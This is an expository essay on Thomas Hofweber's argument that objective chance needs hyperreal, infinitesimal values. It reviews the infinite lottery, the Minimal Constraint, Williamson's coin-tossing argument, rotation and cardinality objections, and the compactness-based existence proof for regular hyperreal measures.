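# Hofweber's "Infinitesimal Chances" and hyperreal-valued objective probability

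## Why Hofweber holds that real numbers cannot measure chance

Chance, or objective probability, is a feature of events in the world that comes in degrees and does not depend on what anyone believes. An atom, for example, has some chance of decaying within the hour whether or not a physicist is watching it. Probability theory ordinarily measures chance with real numbers from 0 to 1. In *Infinitesimal Chances*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber (2014) argues that the real numbers are too coarse to measure chance, and that we need number systems containing infinitesimals, positive numbers that are infinitely small. He does not think infinitesimals are enough by themselves, so he adds two claims. The first, the non-locality of chance, is that local facts, such as the chances of a complex event's parts, do not always settle the chance of the whole event. The second, flexible measurement, is that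 one may choose the number system to suit the events being measured.

### Chances, events and measures

A credence is a person's degree of belief. Someone who wrongly suspects a fair coin of being loaded may have a credence of 0.9 in heads, although the chance of heads is 1/2. A rule that David Lewis named the Principal Principle connects credence to chance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* states it, reasonable people who know the chance of an outcome, and know nothing else relevant, set their credence to that chance. Much of the older case for infinitesimal probabilities concerned credence, and not all of its arguments carry over to Hofweber's thesis, which concerns chance.

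The sample space of a chance process is the set of its basic outcomes, such as the six faces of a die. An event is a set of outcomes, and it occurs when the actual outcome belongs to that set. For example, the event "even" is the set of 2, 4 and 6. The empty set represents the impossible event, such as the die landing on six and not on six. A probability measure assigns each event a number, with 1 for the whole sample space. It must at least be finitely additive, meaning that if finitely many events exclude one another, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Andrei Kolmogorov's standard axioms also require countable additivity, which extends this rule to infinite lists with one event for each natural number. A measure is regular if the impossible event is the only event to which it assigns 0.

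Regularity costs nothing with a die. It becomes a problem when there are infinitely many outcomes.

### The fair lottery

In a fair lottery with n tickets, each ticket has chance 1/n of winning. Suppose instead that there are infinitely many tickets, all equally likely to be drawn, and that one of them will win. Hofweber and Schindler (2016), in *Hyperreal-Valued Probability Measures Approximating a Real-Valued Measure*, trace the problem of assigning real-valued chances to these tickets to the Archimedean property of the real numbers, by which any positive real number is larger than 1/n for some natural number n. Suppose each ticket had a positive real chance r. For a large enough n, 1/n is smaller than r, so n tickets together have chance n times r, which is more than 1, and no event can have a chance above 1. If r is one in a million, for example, a million and one tickets have a combined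 chance above 1. A smaller r only means that more tickets are needed to exceed 1. So each ticket must have chance 0, the same as the chance of its being both drawn and not drawn, even though one of the tickets will win.

This derivation needs only finite additivity. Countable additivity makes the problem worse for real numbers, because the chances of the numbered tickets would have to add up to 1, but infinitely many zeros add up to 0. Someone who accepts the standard axioms might therefore reject the lottery as incoherent. It is harder to reject the dart example on those grounds, because standard probability theory allows it. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, imagines a dart thrown at a board so that its chance of landing in any region is proportional to the region's area, and asks about the vertical line that bisects the board. For every n, the line lies inside a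 strip 1/n as wide as the board, so the chance of hitting it is below every 1/n. The only real-valued chance that small is 0, yet the dart could land on the line. In a 1969 remark quoted at the start of Wenmackers's *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg said that a value of zero conflicts with the intuition that "there is some chance of hitting the point".

An infinitesimal is a number greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every natural number n. No real number is infinitesimal. A hyperreal field is an ordered number system that extends the reals, contains infinitesimals and has the same first-order properties as the reals, meaning those that can be stated by talking about numbers but not sets of numbers. Easwaran sketches why such systems exist. Take all the first-order truths about the real numbers, and add statements that a new name, c, refers to a number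 greater than 0 and smaller than every positive real r, with one statement for each r. Any finite set of these statements holds in the ordinary reals, because c can name a positive real smaller than the finitely many values of r they mention. By the compactness theorem of logic, if every finite set of the statements has a model, then all of them together have one, and in that model c is an infinitesimal.

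One can therefore add, multiply, divide and compare hyperreals just as one does reals. But hyperreals do not satisfy the least-upper-bound principle, the principle that every non-empty set of numbers with an upper bound has a smallest upper bound. The set of infinitesimals, for example, has upper bounds but no smallest one. No infinitesimal can be an upper bound, because doubling a positive infinitesimal gives a larger one, and any bound that is not infinitesimal can be halved to give a smaller bound. The usual definition of an infinite sum relies on the least-upper-bound principle, so countable additivity has no direct counterpart, and Hofweber and Schindler require only that a hyperreal-valued measure be finitely additive. In *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures* (2014), Hofweber treats this as unfinished technical work, since nothing in principle prevents a new definition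 of infinite sums, though a critic may see it as a drawback.

Back in the lottery, let each ticket have the infinitesimal chance ε. Any k tickets together have chance kε, which remains infinitesimal and so never threatens to pass 1, however large the natural number k. The event that none of those k tickets wins has chance 1 − kε, a shade under certainty. Each ticket now has more chance than a contradiction and exactly as much as any other ticket. (Sets such as the even-numbered tickets need values too, and a theorem discussed later guarantees that a consistent assignment exists. There are also many hyperreal fields to choose from, which becomes a difficulty of its own.)

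### The Minimal Constraint

Infinitesimals can separate the winning ticket from a contradiction, but Hofweber still has to show that a measure of chance must separate them. Many mathematicians accept that events of probability zero happen all the time. Hofweber rejects this because of a principle he calls the Minimal Constraint: what has chance 0 does not happen, and what has chance 1 does. Matthew Parker, himself a critic of regularity, quotes Hofweber in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability* as holding this to be "a conceptual truth about chance", given that 0 is the lowest possible measure and 1 the highest. The idea is that an event that happens had a better chance of happening than a conceptually incoherent one. Since the incoherent event has the lowest measure, the event that happened must have a higher one.

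The half about chance 1 follows from the half about chance 0. If p has chance 1, then by additivity its negation has chance 0, so the negation is false and p is true. Real-valued chances violate both halves in the lottery. If ticket 7 wins, something with chance 0 has happened, and ticket 7's losing, which had chance 1, has not happened.

Lewis had earlier written that "Zero chance is no chance, and nothing with zero chance ever happens", a line that Parker sets beside Hofweber's. Lewis also wanted credences to be regular, but for a different reason. As Easwaran reconstructs it, a person who learns something revises each credence by a formula that divides by her prior credence in what she has learned, and this is impossible if that prior credence is 0. Easwaran answers that one can take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. This exchange concerns the revision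 of beliefs, whereas Hofweber's constraint has to be justified by what chance is.

It is also weaker than regularity. The Minimal Constraint links chance to what actually happens, while regularity links it to what could happen. Suppose a measure gives three tickets the chances 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the third ticket loses. Nothing has violated the constraint, even if the third ticket could have won. To get from one principle to the other takes an argument like this:

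1. The Minimal Constraint holds in every possible situation and not just in the actual one. If it is a conceptual truth, it does.
2. Let p be something that could happen. Then in some possible situation p does happen, and by step 1 its chance in that situation is above 0.
3. The chance of p in that situation is the same as its actual chance.
4. So the actual chance of p is above 0.

The argument depends mainly on step 3, which is plausible for a lottery, where the machine and the laws of nature fix the chances before the draw and the same machine could have delivered another ticket. Step 3 is false if "could" has its widest sense. An urn that holds only red balls has no chance of yielding a blue one, though somebody could have put a blue ball in it. So regularity, as a claim about chance, has to concern what is possible given the actual set-up, and the sample space must leave out everything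 else. Anyone who thinks that chances depend on the whole pattern of outcomes in the world, including future ones, has a further reason to resist step 3, since a different outcome would change the pattern.

The fair lottery doesn't require the modal steps. Some ticket wins, and by the Minimal Constraint its chance is not 0. Because the lottery is fair, every other ticket has the same chance, so no ticket has chance 0. Any event other than the impossible one contains at least one ticket, and by additivity its chance is at least that ticket's chance. The measure is therefore regular. The lottery probably persuades people so quickly because its symmetry replaces step 3, which is needed in other cases.

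### What the choice of numbers commits one to

In the abstract of *Infinitesimal Chances*, Hofweber says he thinks that using real numbers to measure chance commits us to substantial and wrong claims about objective chance. He supposes that most philosophers instead regard the mathematics as neutral, with probability theory describing the degrees of chance and leaving the nature of chance as an open question for metaphysics.

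The lottery shows what such a commitment could be. Someone who insists on real values for it has three options. She can deny the Minimal Constraint and accept that things with the lowest possible chance happen. She can deny that any process could have infinitely many equally likely outcomes. Or she can hold that the number is only part of the truth about an event's chance, so that two events with measure 0 may still differ in how likely they are. Each of these is a claim about chance, and none follows from writing probabilities as decimals. This much of Hofweber's case looks right even if one disagrees with him about which claim is false.

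Using hyperreal values also brings commitments, including finer differences between events than anyone had required. Timothy Williamson's argument about an endless run of heads relies on these differences, and Hofweber needs the non-locality of chance because of that argument.

### Can set inclusion do the work instead?

Easwaran argues that the numbers assigned to events only partly determine which is more likely. He is writing about credence, but the proposal also applies to chance. The intuitive case for regularity assumes that if p is more likely than q, then p must have the larger number, which Easwaran calls the numerical fallacy. A probability model consists of a set of outcomes, a family of events and a measure, and all three can be used to compare events. On his proposal, p is more likely than q if p has the larger number, or if q is a proper part of p, meaning that p contains every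 outcome in q and some others besides. The empty set is a proper part of every other event, so ticket 7's winning is more likely than a contradiction, although both have measure 0, and no infinitesimals are needed.

Inclusion leaves many events unranked, and Easwaran grants that his ordering is not total. For example, it does not rank ticket 7 against the pair of tickets 8 and 9, because both events have measure 0 and neither contains the other. Yet holding two tickets in a fair lottery is surely better than holding one. The ordering also does not rank ticket 7 against ticket 8, so it cannot distinguish "equally likely" from "not comparable", which is an odd distinction to lose when the lottery is fair. Infinitesimal values settle both cases by assigning ε to a single ticket and 2ε to a pair. They also preserve every ranking that inclusion gets right. Parker (2012), in *More Trouble for Regular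 Probabilities*, proves that a regular measure always gives a proper part a lower probability than the whole, because the whole is the part plus a non-empty remainder, and that remainder has positive probability.

Easwaran's second proposal works better. It takes conditional probability as basic and compares how likely two events are given that at least one of them occurs. Given that the winner is 7, 8 or 9, ticket 7 has probability 1/3 and the pair has 2/3, so the pair is more likely. But this test misses some differences that inclusion captures. Suppose the even-numbered tickets have measure 1/2, and a larger set contains them plus ticket 1. Conditional on the larger set, the evens have real-valued probability 1, the same as the larger set itself, so the extra ticket makes no difference. Combining the two tests could recover most of the comparisons one would want.

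Hofweber's best reply, then, is to accept that Easwaran's apparatus draws the distinction and point out that Easwaran has conceded the negative half of the thesis, that real numbers alone cannot measure chance. If ticket 7 has more chance than a contradiction, then its chance is not the lowest there is, and a function that assigns it the lowest number does not by itself measure chance. They still disagree about whether to replace the reals with hyperreals or keep the reals and supplement them. Easwaran is on firmer ground here, because he objects that hyperreals add structure that corresponds to nothing in chance itself, and neither the lottery nor the Minimal Constraint answers that objection.

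### Could something with zero chance have a cause?

Alexander Pruss (2017), in *Zero chance events*, gives a reason to doubt the Minimal Constraint. Suppose an atom decays at exactly time t. The chance of its decaying at that instant may well be zero. Pruss agrees that a zero chance explains nothing, since the atom's turning into a square circle at t also has zero chance. But he suggests that the atom has a causal power to decay at t and no power to become a square circle. The power to decay at t is so weak that its chance "has to be quantified as zero". Weak powers sometimes prevail over stronger ones, and when this one does, it explains the decay. If this is coherent, an event with zero chance can happen and have a cause.

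A defender of Hofweber can accept nearly all of this and ask why the power has to be quantified as zero. On Pruss's own account, a stronger power has a higher chance of prevailing. A minimal power is stronger than none, so one would expect its chance to be greater than zero. The two get the same value only because chances are measured with real numbers. An infinitesimal would distinguish them, as it would for a ticket in the lottery.

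Pruss can deny that chance measures the strength of powers. He considers an atom that is twice as likely to decay between times 0 and 2 as between times 0 and 1, although the two intervals contain equally many instants and hence equally many powers to decay at an instant. He suggests, as one response, that chances and powers each carry information that the other lacks, in which case a genuine power can have zero chance without contradiction. He is inclined to reject exact decay times altogether, which would remove this counterexample to the Minimal Constraint, along with one of the more physical illustrations of why anyone would want infinitesimals. Still, the position is intelligible, and this casts some doubt on calling the Minimal Constraint a "conceptual truth". Pruss does not seem to be confused about the word "chance" when he entertains a zero-chance event that happens. Hofweber can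 reply that Pruss has let a familiar number system shape the concept, but this reply succeeds only if the comparative premise, that whatever happens had a better chance than an absurdity, is more secure than the practice of measuring chance with real numbers.

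## Williamson's coin argument and the non-locality of chance

In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals cannot save regularity, because an endless run of heads has chance 0 whatever number system one uses. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let x be the chance that every toss lands heads (*all-heads*), and y the chance that every toss after the first lands heads (*later-heads*).

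1. All-heads occurs exactly when the first toss lands heads and later-heads also occurs.
2. The coin is fair and the tosses are independent, so x = y/2.
3. All-heads and later-heads are alike in every qualitative respect. Each is an endless run of heads from the same coin at one-second intervals, and later-heads merely starts a second later. So x = y.
4. Therefore x = x/2, and only 0 is equal to half of itself. So x = 0.

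As Parker points out, the argument uses only properties that the reals and hyperreals share. Half of an infinitesimal is a smaller infinitesimal, just as half a million is less than a million. But a fair coin could land heads every time, and then something with chance 0 would have happened, contrary to Hofweber's Minimal Constraint.

Anyone who wants a regular measure must therefore reject step 3 and accept that y = 2x. An outcome here is an infinite sequence of heads and tails. All-heads contains one such sequence. Later-heads contains two, because the first toss can land either way, and each has chance y/2, which is x. Likewise, the event that every toss after the tenth lands heads contains 1,024 sequences and has chance 1,024x.

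Oddly, the chance that every toss from now on will land heads therefore doubles every second, even though the coin has not changed and infinitely many tosses still lie ahead. Before the first toss, this chance is x. A second later it is 2x, whatever the first toss showed, and a second after that it is 4x.

### Hofweber's reply

In *Infinitesimal Chances*, Hofweber uses the non-locality of chance to resist step 3. He rejects a principle he calls conjunctive local determination, which Parker describes as close to the claim that the chances of independent events entirely determine the chance that all of them occur. All-heads and later-heads each require an infinite sequence of independent events, each with chance 1/2. If those chances determined the chance of the whole sequence, x would equal y, but Hofweber denies that they do.

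The principle is plainly right for finitely many tosses, since their chances multiply. For infinitely many, standard probability theory takes the limit of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which is 0. Parker sides with Williamson but says that appealing to this limit would beg the question, because it assumes the axioms and the number system that defenders of regularity want to revise. In a hyperreal field, the finite products show only that x is smaller than 1/2ⁿ for every natural number n. Every positive infinitesimal meets that condition, so it doesn't determine whether the chance is x or 2x.

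There is also a reason to reject conjunctive local determination that is independent of Williamson's argument. Suppose two independent coins each have an infinitesimal chance of landing heads on every toss, for ever. The chance that both do is the product of two infinitesimals, which is infinitely smaller than either. But this event also requires an endless list of independent events with chance 1/2, because the tosses of the two coins can be listed alternately. So two conjunctions can have very different chances even though the chances of their conjuncts form the same list. Anyone who accepts infinitesimal chances for endless runs, and multiplies the chances of independent coins, is already committed to rejecting the principle.

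### Physical likeness

Williamson does not rely on conjunctive local determination, so one can reject that principle and still think that x = y. He pairs each toss with the next one and observes that the pairing preserves "the physical structure of the set-up". His reason for step 3 is that all-heads and later-heads are physically alike, and the matching chances of their parts are only one aspect of this likeness. The two-coin example does not help Hofweber, since tossing two coins is physically different from tossing one.

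Parker spells out why physical likeness should matter:

1. The laws of physics are the same at every place and time.
2. The laws and the local qualitative circumstances determine the chance of an event.
3. So two events that differ at most in where and when they would occur, or in which particular objects they involve, have the same chance.

The conclusion concerns chance, but Parker extends it to credence through the Principal Principle. To keep regularity, one has to deny either that the laws are the same everywhere or that laws and local circumstances fix the chances. Parker reports that Hofweber denies the second claim.

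A variant of Williamson's adds a second coin, exactly like the first, whose own endless series starts at the moment of the first coin's second toss. From then on, the two coins are tossed simultaneously. Let x be the chance that the first coin always lands heads. If the second coin's chance is also x, then from that moment on the first coin is twice as likely as the second to land heads throughout, merely because it has already been tossed once, though that toss has no influence on the later ones. If the second coin's chance is 2x, the two coins are equally likely to land heads throughout from that moment on, but the second coin's complete series is twice as likely to be all heads as the first's, which began one second earlier. Any other value makes the chances unequal in both comparisons.

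Hofweber can fairly say that this conflicts with no observation. A run of n heads has chance 1/2ⁿ whenever it starts, so the chances of all finite outcomes are unchanged. The evidence that laws and local circumstances fix chances comes from finite experiments, and extending the principle to endless series is an extrapolation. But he cannot add that the discrepancy is too small to matter. Howson, another critic of Williamson, has suggested that infinitesimal asymmetries fall within an acceptable margin of error. Parker replies that someone who tolerates infinitesimal errors doesn't need infinitesimals, because real-valued probability is already that accurate. This reply seems decisive against Hofweber in particular, because his thesis is that infinitesimal differences in chance are real.

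So denying Parker's second premise is coherent, but it makes the chance of an endless run depend on things that have no influence on the coin. Parker concludes that if regularity requires this, we should be very sceptical of the arguments for regularity. That is reasonable if chance is supposed to be a physical quantity. Hofweber has to be more confident in the Minimal Constraint than in the idea that a toss with no causal influence makes no difference to the chances.

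### Attempts to find a difference between the events

Other critics of Williamson have tried to avoid this drawback by arguing that all-heads and later-heads are not alike. Ruth Weintraub replied in 2008 that pairing each toss with its successor preserves the features of the individual tosses but misses a feature of the whole. The later tosses are only some of the tosses and occupy only part of the time that the whole series takes. Weintraub thinks this can account for the difference in chance.

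Parker answers that inclusion is a relation between the two runs and doesn't change the intrinsic character of either. Weintraub could instead say that the whole series lasts a second longer, but this requires an unusual notion of duration, since both series last for ever. Parker then uses special relativity to construct a version of the case in which one series lasts longer than the other, or its period of time includes the other's, only relative to a frame of reference. An appeal to inclusion or duration would then make the chances depend on the observer.

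Howson (2016), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, argues that Williamson is wrong to call the two events isomorphic. Two sets can be isomorphic only if their members pair off one to one. In the usual probability model, all-heads has one member and later-heads has two, so they are not isomorphic and step 3 fails. Parker replies that Williamson was comparing physical happenings, toss by toss, not sets of outcomes. The first toss is irrelevant to later-heads, even if one describes later-heads as "heads and then heads for ever, or tails and then heads for ever". Parker compares this to describing a lottery win as winning and having tuna for lunch, or winning and not having tuna for lunch.

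Howson's own discussion of another case suggests that the dispute doesn't depend on counting outcomes. Suppose the coin has always been tossed and always will be. The events of heads from toss 1 onwards and heads from toss 2 onwards now each contain infinitely many sequences, because the earlier tosses can land in any pattern, so the contrast between one outcome and two disappears. Shifting every toss by one place turns one set into the other, member by member. Howson still denies that the chances must be equal, since any two sets of the same size can be paired off somehow, and he concludes that the theorem that such shifts preserve probability fails. In a later paper, *A Better Way of Framing Williamson’s Coin-Tossing Argument* (2019), he recasts the whole argument in terms of shifts and maintains that it still fails. But Parker says that regularity requires giving up exactly this shift-invariance.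 Howson expects that this will not worry mathematicians who use hyperreals to help prove results about real-valued probability. Hofweber can't set the problem aside in the same way, because he takes infinitesimals to measure chance itself.

Howson (2019) asks, in the subtitle of *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, whether the argument was refuted before it was published. In 1969 Bernstein and Wattenberg had proved that a hyperreal-valued measure can give every point between 0 and 1 the same positive infinitesimal probability. Written in binary, these points correspond to endless sequences of heads and tails. The theorem shows that regularity is consistent with the mathematics of coin tossing, and that step 3 does not follow from fairness and independence alone. It doesn't show that a coin's physical chances could behave this way, which is the question Williamson raises.

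Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers (2018) think that Williamson conflates two models. In one, the record of outcomes begins with the first toss, and the sequence of nothing but heads represents all-heads. In the other, the record begins with the second toss, and the same sequence represents later-heads. They accept that all-heads in the first model has the same probability as later-heads in the second, but say that nothing follows about their probabilities within a single model. Parker agrees that nothing follows from this alone. But Williamson claims that any accurate model containing both events must give them the same probability because they are physically alike, and relabelling the outcomes has no bearing on that claim.

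The three authors illustrate the supposed mistake with an argument about a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, each with chance ε. If one ticket is removed before the draw, each remaining ticket should have a slightly higher chance, ε/(1 − ε). Yet the urn looks the same as before, so the chance should still be ε, and the two values are equal only if ε is 0. Parker thinks that their diagnosis fails here for the same reason, but he also finds a gap in the argument. Removing a ticket raises the chance that the winner is among the others from 1 − ε to 1. It does not follow that any particular ticket's chance rises, unless one assumes something like countable additivity, which defenders of infinitesimals already reject. So the lottery, the most persuasive example for Hofweber's side, poses less of a problem for infinitesimal chances than the coin does. Parker adds only that there might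 be some selection mechanism for which removing a ticket does change a remaining ticket's chance.

### How many tosses?

Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, object to Williamson's setup. An idea such as "a vast number of tosses" has no exact mathematical form until someone chooses one. Williamson and Parker number the tosses with the natural numbers, which supplies the shift from each toss to the next. Without that shift, later-heads would not be a copy of all-heads. Bottazzi and Katz say that the physical world may contain no such endless sequence, even if the universe is infinite.

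They propose modelling the number of tosses as a hyperfinite number H instead. This is a whole number in a hyperreal system that is larger than every ordinary natural number but obeys the usual rules of arithmetic. The chance that all H tosses land heads is 1/2ᴴ, a positive infinitesimal. Later-heads has chance 1/2ᴴ⁻¹, which is unsurprisingly twice as large because it involves only H − 1 tosses. Two runs of the same length have the same chance whenever they start, so this model doesn't make chances depend on the date.

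This is an attractive way to model long experiments. But unlike Williamson's series, a series of H tosses has a last toss, number H, so Bottazzi and Katz have replaced his experiment with a different one. That helps Hofweber only if a series without a last toss is impossible, since the Minimal Constraint is meant to hold in every possible case. They argue that we have no evidence of such a series in nature, but this does not show that one is impossible.

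### A single throw at a circle

Parker and several earlier writers have given another argument against regularity, which does not use the endless series. It uses a set C of points on a circle, made up of a starting point, the point one radian further round, the point one radian beyond that, and so on without end. No two of these points coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Rotating C by one radian moves every point to the position of the next, so the rotated set is C without its starting point.

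Now suppose we choose a point on the circle at random by throwing a dart at the disc and drawing a radius through the place where it lands. If the chances are rotationally symmetric, C and the rotated set have the same chance. But the chance of C is also the chance of the rotated set plus the chance of the starting point, by finite additivity. So the starting point has chance 0, even though the dart could select it. As with the coin, this follows whether the chances are real or hyperreal.

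The infinitely many points in C are different ways for one throw to turn out, and the experiment takes place in a small region within a few seconds. So one can't avoid the conclusion by saying that the invariance of physical laws applies only to finite experiments, or that no coin could last forever. The argument assumes that a perfectly symmetric throw is possible, but not that laws and local circumstances fix chances.

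A natural first reply for a defender of regularity is that the rotated set has one point fewer than C, so the dart is less likely to hit it. The throw can still be fair in the way the infinite lottery is, with every point having the same infinitesimal chance. Symmetry between infinite sets fails, but here that looks right, because a bet on C wins whenever a bet on the rotated set does, and in one further case.

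But the asymmetry also arises when neither set contains the other. If we cut the circle into seven equal arcs, each about 0.9 radians long, a rotation by one radian moves each arc completely off its old position. Cutting C along the same lines gives seven pieces, none of which shares a point with its rotated copy. The chances of the pieces add up to the chance of C, and the chances of the copies add up to the chance of the rotated set, which is lower. So at least one piece must differ in chance from its copy. Parker makes this point in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, noting that regular probabilities fail to be invariant even for simple, bounded, disjoint sets. It also counts against Weintraub's approach, because neither inclusion nor a difference in duration can explain the unequal chances here.

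How damaging this is depends on whether a perfectly symmetric throw is possible. Parker admits that real dart throws are not perfectly symmetric, and that he knows of no standard physical principle that guarantees such symmetry. If the known laws imply it, a determined defender of regularity can say that those laws need an infinitesimal correction, which no record of frequencies would rule out. Still, a perfectly balanced spinner is at least as easy to conceive as a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, so someone who relies on the lottery has little reason to dismiss the spinner as fantasy. One could compromise by giving up regularity only for the perfectly balanced spinner. Parker finds this unstable, since there is no reason to expect regularity to return as soon as the spinner is slightly off balance. Hofweber cannot adopt this compromise anyway, because the Minimal Constraint allows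 no exceptions.

Pruss concludes that it may be better to keep real-valued probabilities, "where we lack regularity, but it is much easier to get symmetries". The standard measure of length and area is unchanged by every rotation, and the standard measure for coin tosses is unchanged by every reordering of the tosses. With regularity, he says, one has to abandon symmetry in some cases and not in others, in ways that seem ad hoc. Bottazzi and Katz accept that no measure covering the starting point, C and the rotated set can be both regular and rotationally symmetric, but they reply that a fair spinner need not be symmetric under every real-valued rotation, and that one may relax this symmetry in favour of regularity. This is sensible for a model, which one can choose for the features one needs. But Hofweber's claim is about the chances themselves, so he has to hold that no spinner, however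 well made, could have perfectly symmetric chances.

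## Fitting the number system to the events

The arguments from the coin and the spinner rely on symmetry. In *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, Pruss (2012) gave an argument against regularity that relies only on how many numbers a number system contains. He published a full version in 2013. Hofweber answers it with flexible measurement, the last of the three ideas he combines in *Infinitesimal Chances*.

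### More outcomes than numbers

Two sets have the same size, or cardinality, if their members can be paired off one to one. Infinite sets come in different sizes. There are more real numbers than natural numbers, for example, and every set has more subsets than members, so there is no largest size. Whatever hyperreal field one picks, some set is therefore larger. Hofweber presents a simplified version of Pruss's argument:

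1. Pick any hyperreal field, and take a chance process with more possible outcomes than the field has numbers.
2. Arrange the outcomes in a well-ordering, an order in which every non-empty set of outcomes has a first member. The axiom of choice guarantees that such an order exists.
3. For each outcome, consider the event that the actual outcome comes somewhere before it in the order. If a comes before b, the event for b contains everything in the event for a, and also a itself.
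4. Regularity and finite additivity together give a whole a higher chance than any proper part of it, so the event for b has the higher chance.
5. So these events all have different chances. There are as many of them as there are outcomes, and the field does not have that many numbers.

Some possible event must therefore have chance 0. The same problem arises for any bigger field, because some sample space is bigger still. The philosopher Alan Hájek had described this as an arms race between sample spaces and number systems. After seeing Pruss's theorem, he wrote that it "clinches the case" against regularity, at least for any theory resembling Kolmogorov's.

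Mancosu and Massas (2023), in *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory*, prove the stronger result that a field is already too small if it has exactly as many numbers as there are outcomes, provided every set of outcomes has a chance. Since the outcomes and the numbers then pair off, we can treat the measure as a rule that assigns a number in the field to every set of numbers in the field. The proof uses this rule to build a list. The first number is the one assigned to the empty set, and each later number is the one assigned to the set of all numbers already listed. The list continues past all the finite stages if necessary, but it must eventually repeat a number because the field would otherwise run out. At the first repeat, the rule has given the same number to a set and to a larger set that includes it, which a regular measure cannot do. Mancosu and Massas trace this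 reasoning to a 1904 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

The stronger theorem affects the dart because the simplest hyperreal fields have only as many members as there are points on a line, so they cannot supply a regular measure for all sets of points. Yet in a passage of *Infinitesimal Chances* that Mancosu and Massas quote, Hofweber says that for the dart "any hyperreal extension of the real numbers will do". This is wrong if every set of points is an event, but right if the only events are finite sets of points and their complements, because the values kε and 1 − kε from the lottery are then enough, however many points there are. The number system needed therefore depends on which sets count as events, not just on the number of outcomes. One could even escape Pruss's argument by denying that the events in step 3 have chances, but Hofweber doesn't do so.

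### Rigid and flexible measurement

Hofweber accepts Pruss's theorem but denies that it refutes regularity. Pruss picks the field first and then finds a sample space too large for it, which shows that no single field works in every case. This counts against regularity only if we must use the same field in every case. Hofweber calls measurement rigid if one must use the same numbers in every case, and flexible if one may use different numbers in different cases. He thinks of numbers as tools for representing how likely events are, and he sees no reason to commit in advance to one tool for all cases.

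Hofweber's main analogy is counting. The natural numbers measure the size of any finite collection, but measuring the collection of all natural numbers requires infinite cardinal numbers, and no cardinal number measures the collection of all cardinal numbers. These limits don't make 3 the wrong measure for a collection of three things. One could insist on a rigid system that uses 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a single symbol ∞ for every infinite size. This list can measure itself, since its size is ∞. But using it means denying that some infinite collections are larger than others, and Hofweber thinks it is a mistake to deny genuine distinctions in order to keep a number system. He makes the same objection to insisting on real-valued chances, which makes all infinitesimal chances equal to 0.

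The analogy with cardinal numbers works against Pruss, but it fails in another respect. We can compare two collections by pairing off their members before we assign any numbers, and every cardinal has a fixed place among the others, so introducing larger cardinals never changes how two smaller collections compare. The infinitesimals of two different hyperreal fields have no similar connection.

Hájek had anticipated the reply that the number system can be fitted to the events, and objected that with so much freedom "the theory will have to look very different from Kolmogorov's". In response, Hofweber lets the measure take its values in a hyperreal field suited to the family of events, requires only finite additivity, and leaves the rest of Kolmogorov's axioms unchanged.

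Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers point out that even finite probability theory works with different number systems. A fair die needs only fractions, whereas a biased coin with chance 1/√2 of heads needs √2 as well. This is easy to miss because the real numbers include every number a finite case requires. Flexibility about the number system therefore looks less like a departure from ordinary practice. The bigger departure from Kolmogorov is the loss of countable additivity, and Hájek has a point here, since much of the standard theory relies on it. But Kolmogorov himself introduced the axiom as an arbitrary restriction, writing "We limit ourselves, arbitrarily" in a remark that Wenmackers quotes.

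### Why there is always a suitable field

Fitting the number system to the events requires a suitable hyperreal field in each case, and Hofweber and Schindler prove that one exists. For any countably additive, real-valued measure on an infinite sample space, there is a hyperreal field and a regular, finitely additive measure with values in it that assigns a chance to every set of outcomes. Wherever the original measure is defined, the new value differs from the old one by at most an infinitesimal. For instance, if we pick a number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random, the chance that it is below 1/3 is within an infinitesimal of 1/3, and each single point gets a positive chance. Hofweber and Schindler say that the result was already known and that their contribution is an elementary proof.

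The proof uses the compactness theorem, the same theorem that shows that hyperreal fields exist. For the uniform pick, write down an infinite list of demands:

- All first-order truths about the real numbers hold.
- The whole interval from 0 to 1 has value 1.
- Every non-empty set of points has a value above 0.
- If finitely many sets do not overlap, the value of their union is the sum of their values.
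- If a set has a length, its value differs from that length by less than 1/n, for every natural number n.

The point 1/2 has length 0, so its value must be positive but smaller than 1/100, 1/1,000 and every other 1/n. No real number meets all these demands. But any finite selection from the list involves only finitely many sets and has a strictest bound. Suppose the bound is 1/100 and the sets are the point 1/2, everything to its left and everything to its right. We can give the point 1/200 and each side 1/2 − 1/400. These values are positive, add up to 1, and are all within 1/100 of the lengths. If a different selection has the bound 1/1,000,000, we choose a smaller value for the point.

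The general case works the same way. If a selection mentions n sets, they cut the interval into at most 2ⁿ pieces, where two points are in the same piece if they belong to exactly the same sets. We give each non-empty piece a positive real value, and the value of a set is the sum of the values of its pieces. To keep these values close to the lengths, we take a tiny amount from the pieces with positive length and share it among the pieces with length 0. Some pieces may have no defined length, because standard measure theory doesn't assign one to every set. Hofweber and Schindler combine such a piece with others until the group has a length, then divide the group's value equally among its pieces.

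So the real numbers can satisfy any finite set of the conditions. By the compactness theorem, some number system satisfies all of them. This system has the same first-order properties as the reals, and in it the point 1/2 has an infinitesimal value.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the fair lottery on the natural numbers, because it starts from a countably additive real-valued measure and the lottery has none. But the method still works if we drop the conditions about length and add that all tickets have the same value, which is below every 1/n. Any finite selection of these conditions involves only finitely many sets of tickets. We can choose a large finite pool that includes every ticket mentioned individually and at least one ticket from each non-empty set mentioned, and let the value of each set be the proportion of the pool that belongs to it. All the selected conditions then hold,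 so there is a regular measure for the lottery that treats the tickets equally and assigns a chance to every set of tickets, including the even numbers.

These proofs establish that a field and a measure exist without describing either. They also don't show that every sufficiently large field is suitable, although Hofweber sometimes writes as if they did. In *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures* he says that a field is suitable if and only if it is large enough, and in *Infinitesimal Chances* he conjectures that among fields larger than the set of events "Any one of them will do". But Hofweber and Schindler prove only that there is a suitable field with no more members than there are sets of outcomes.

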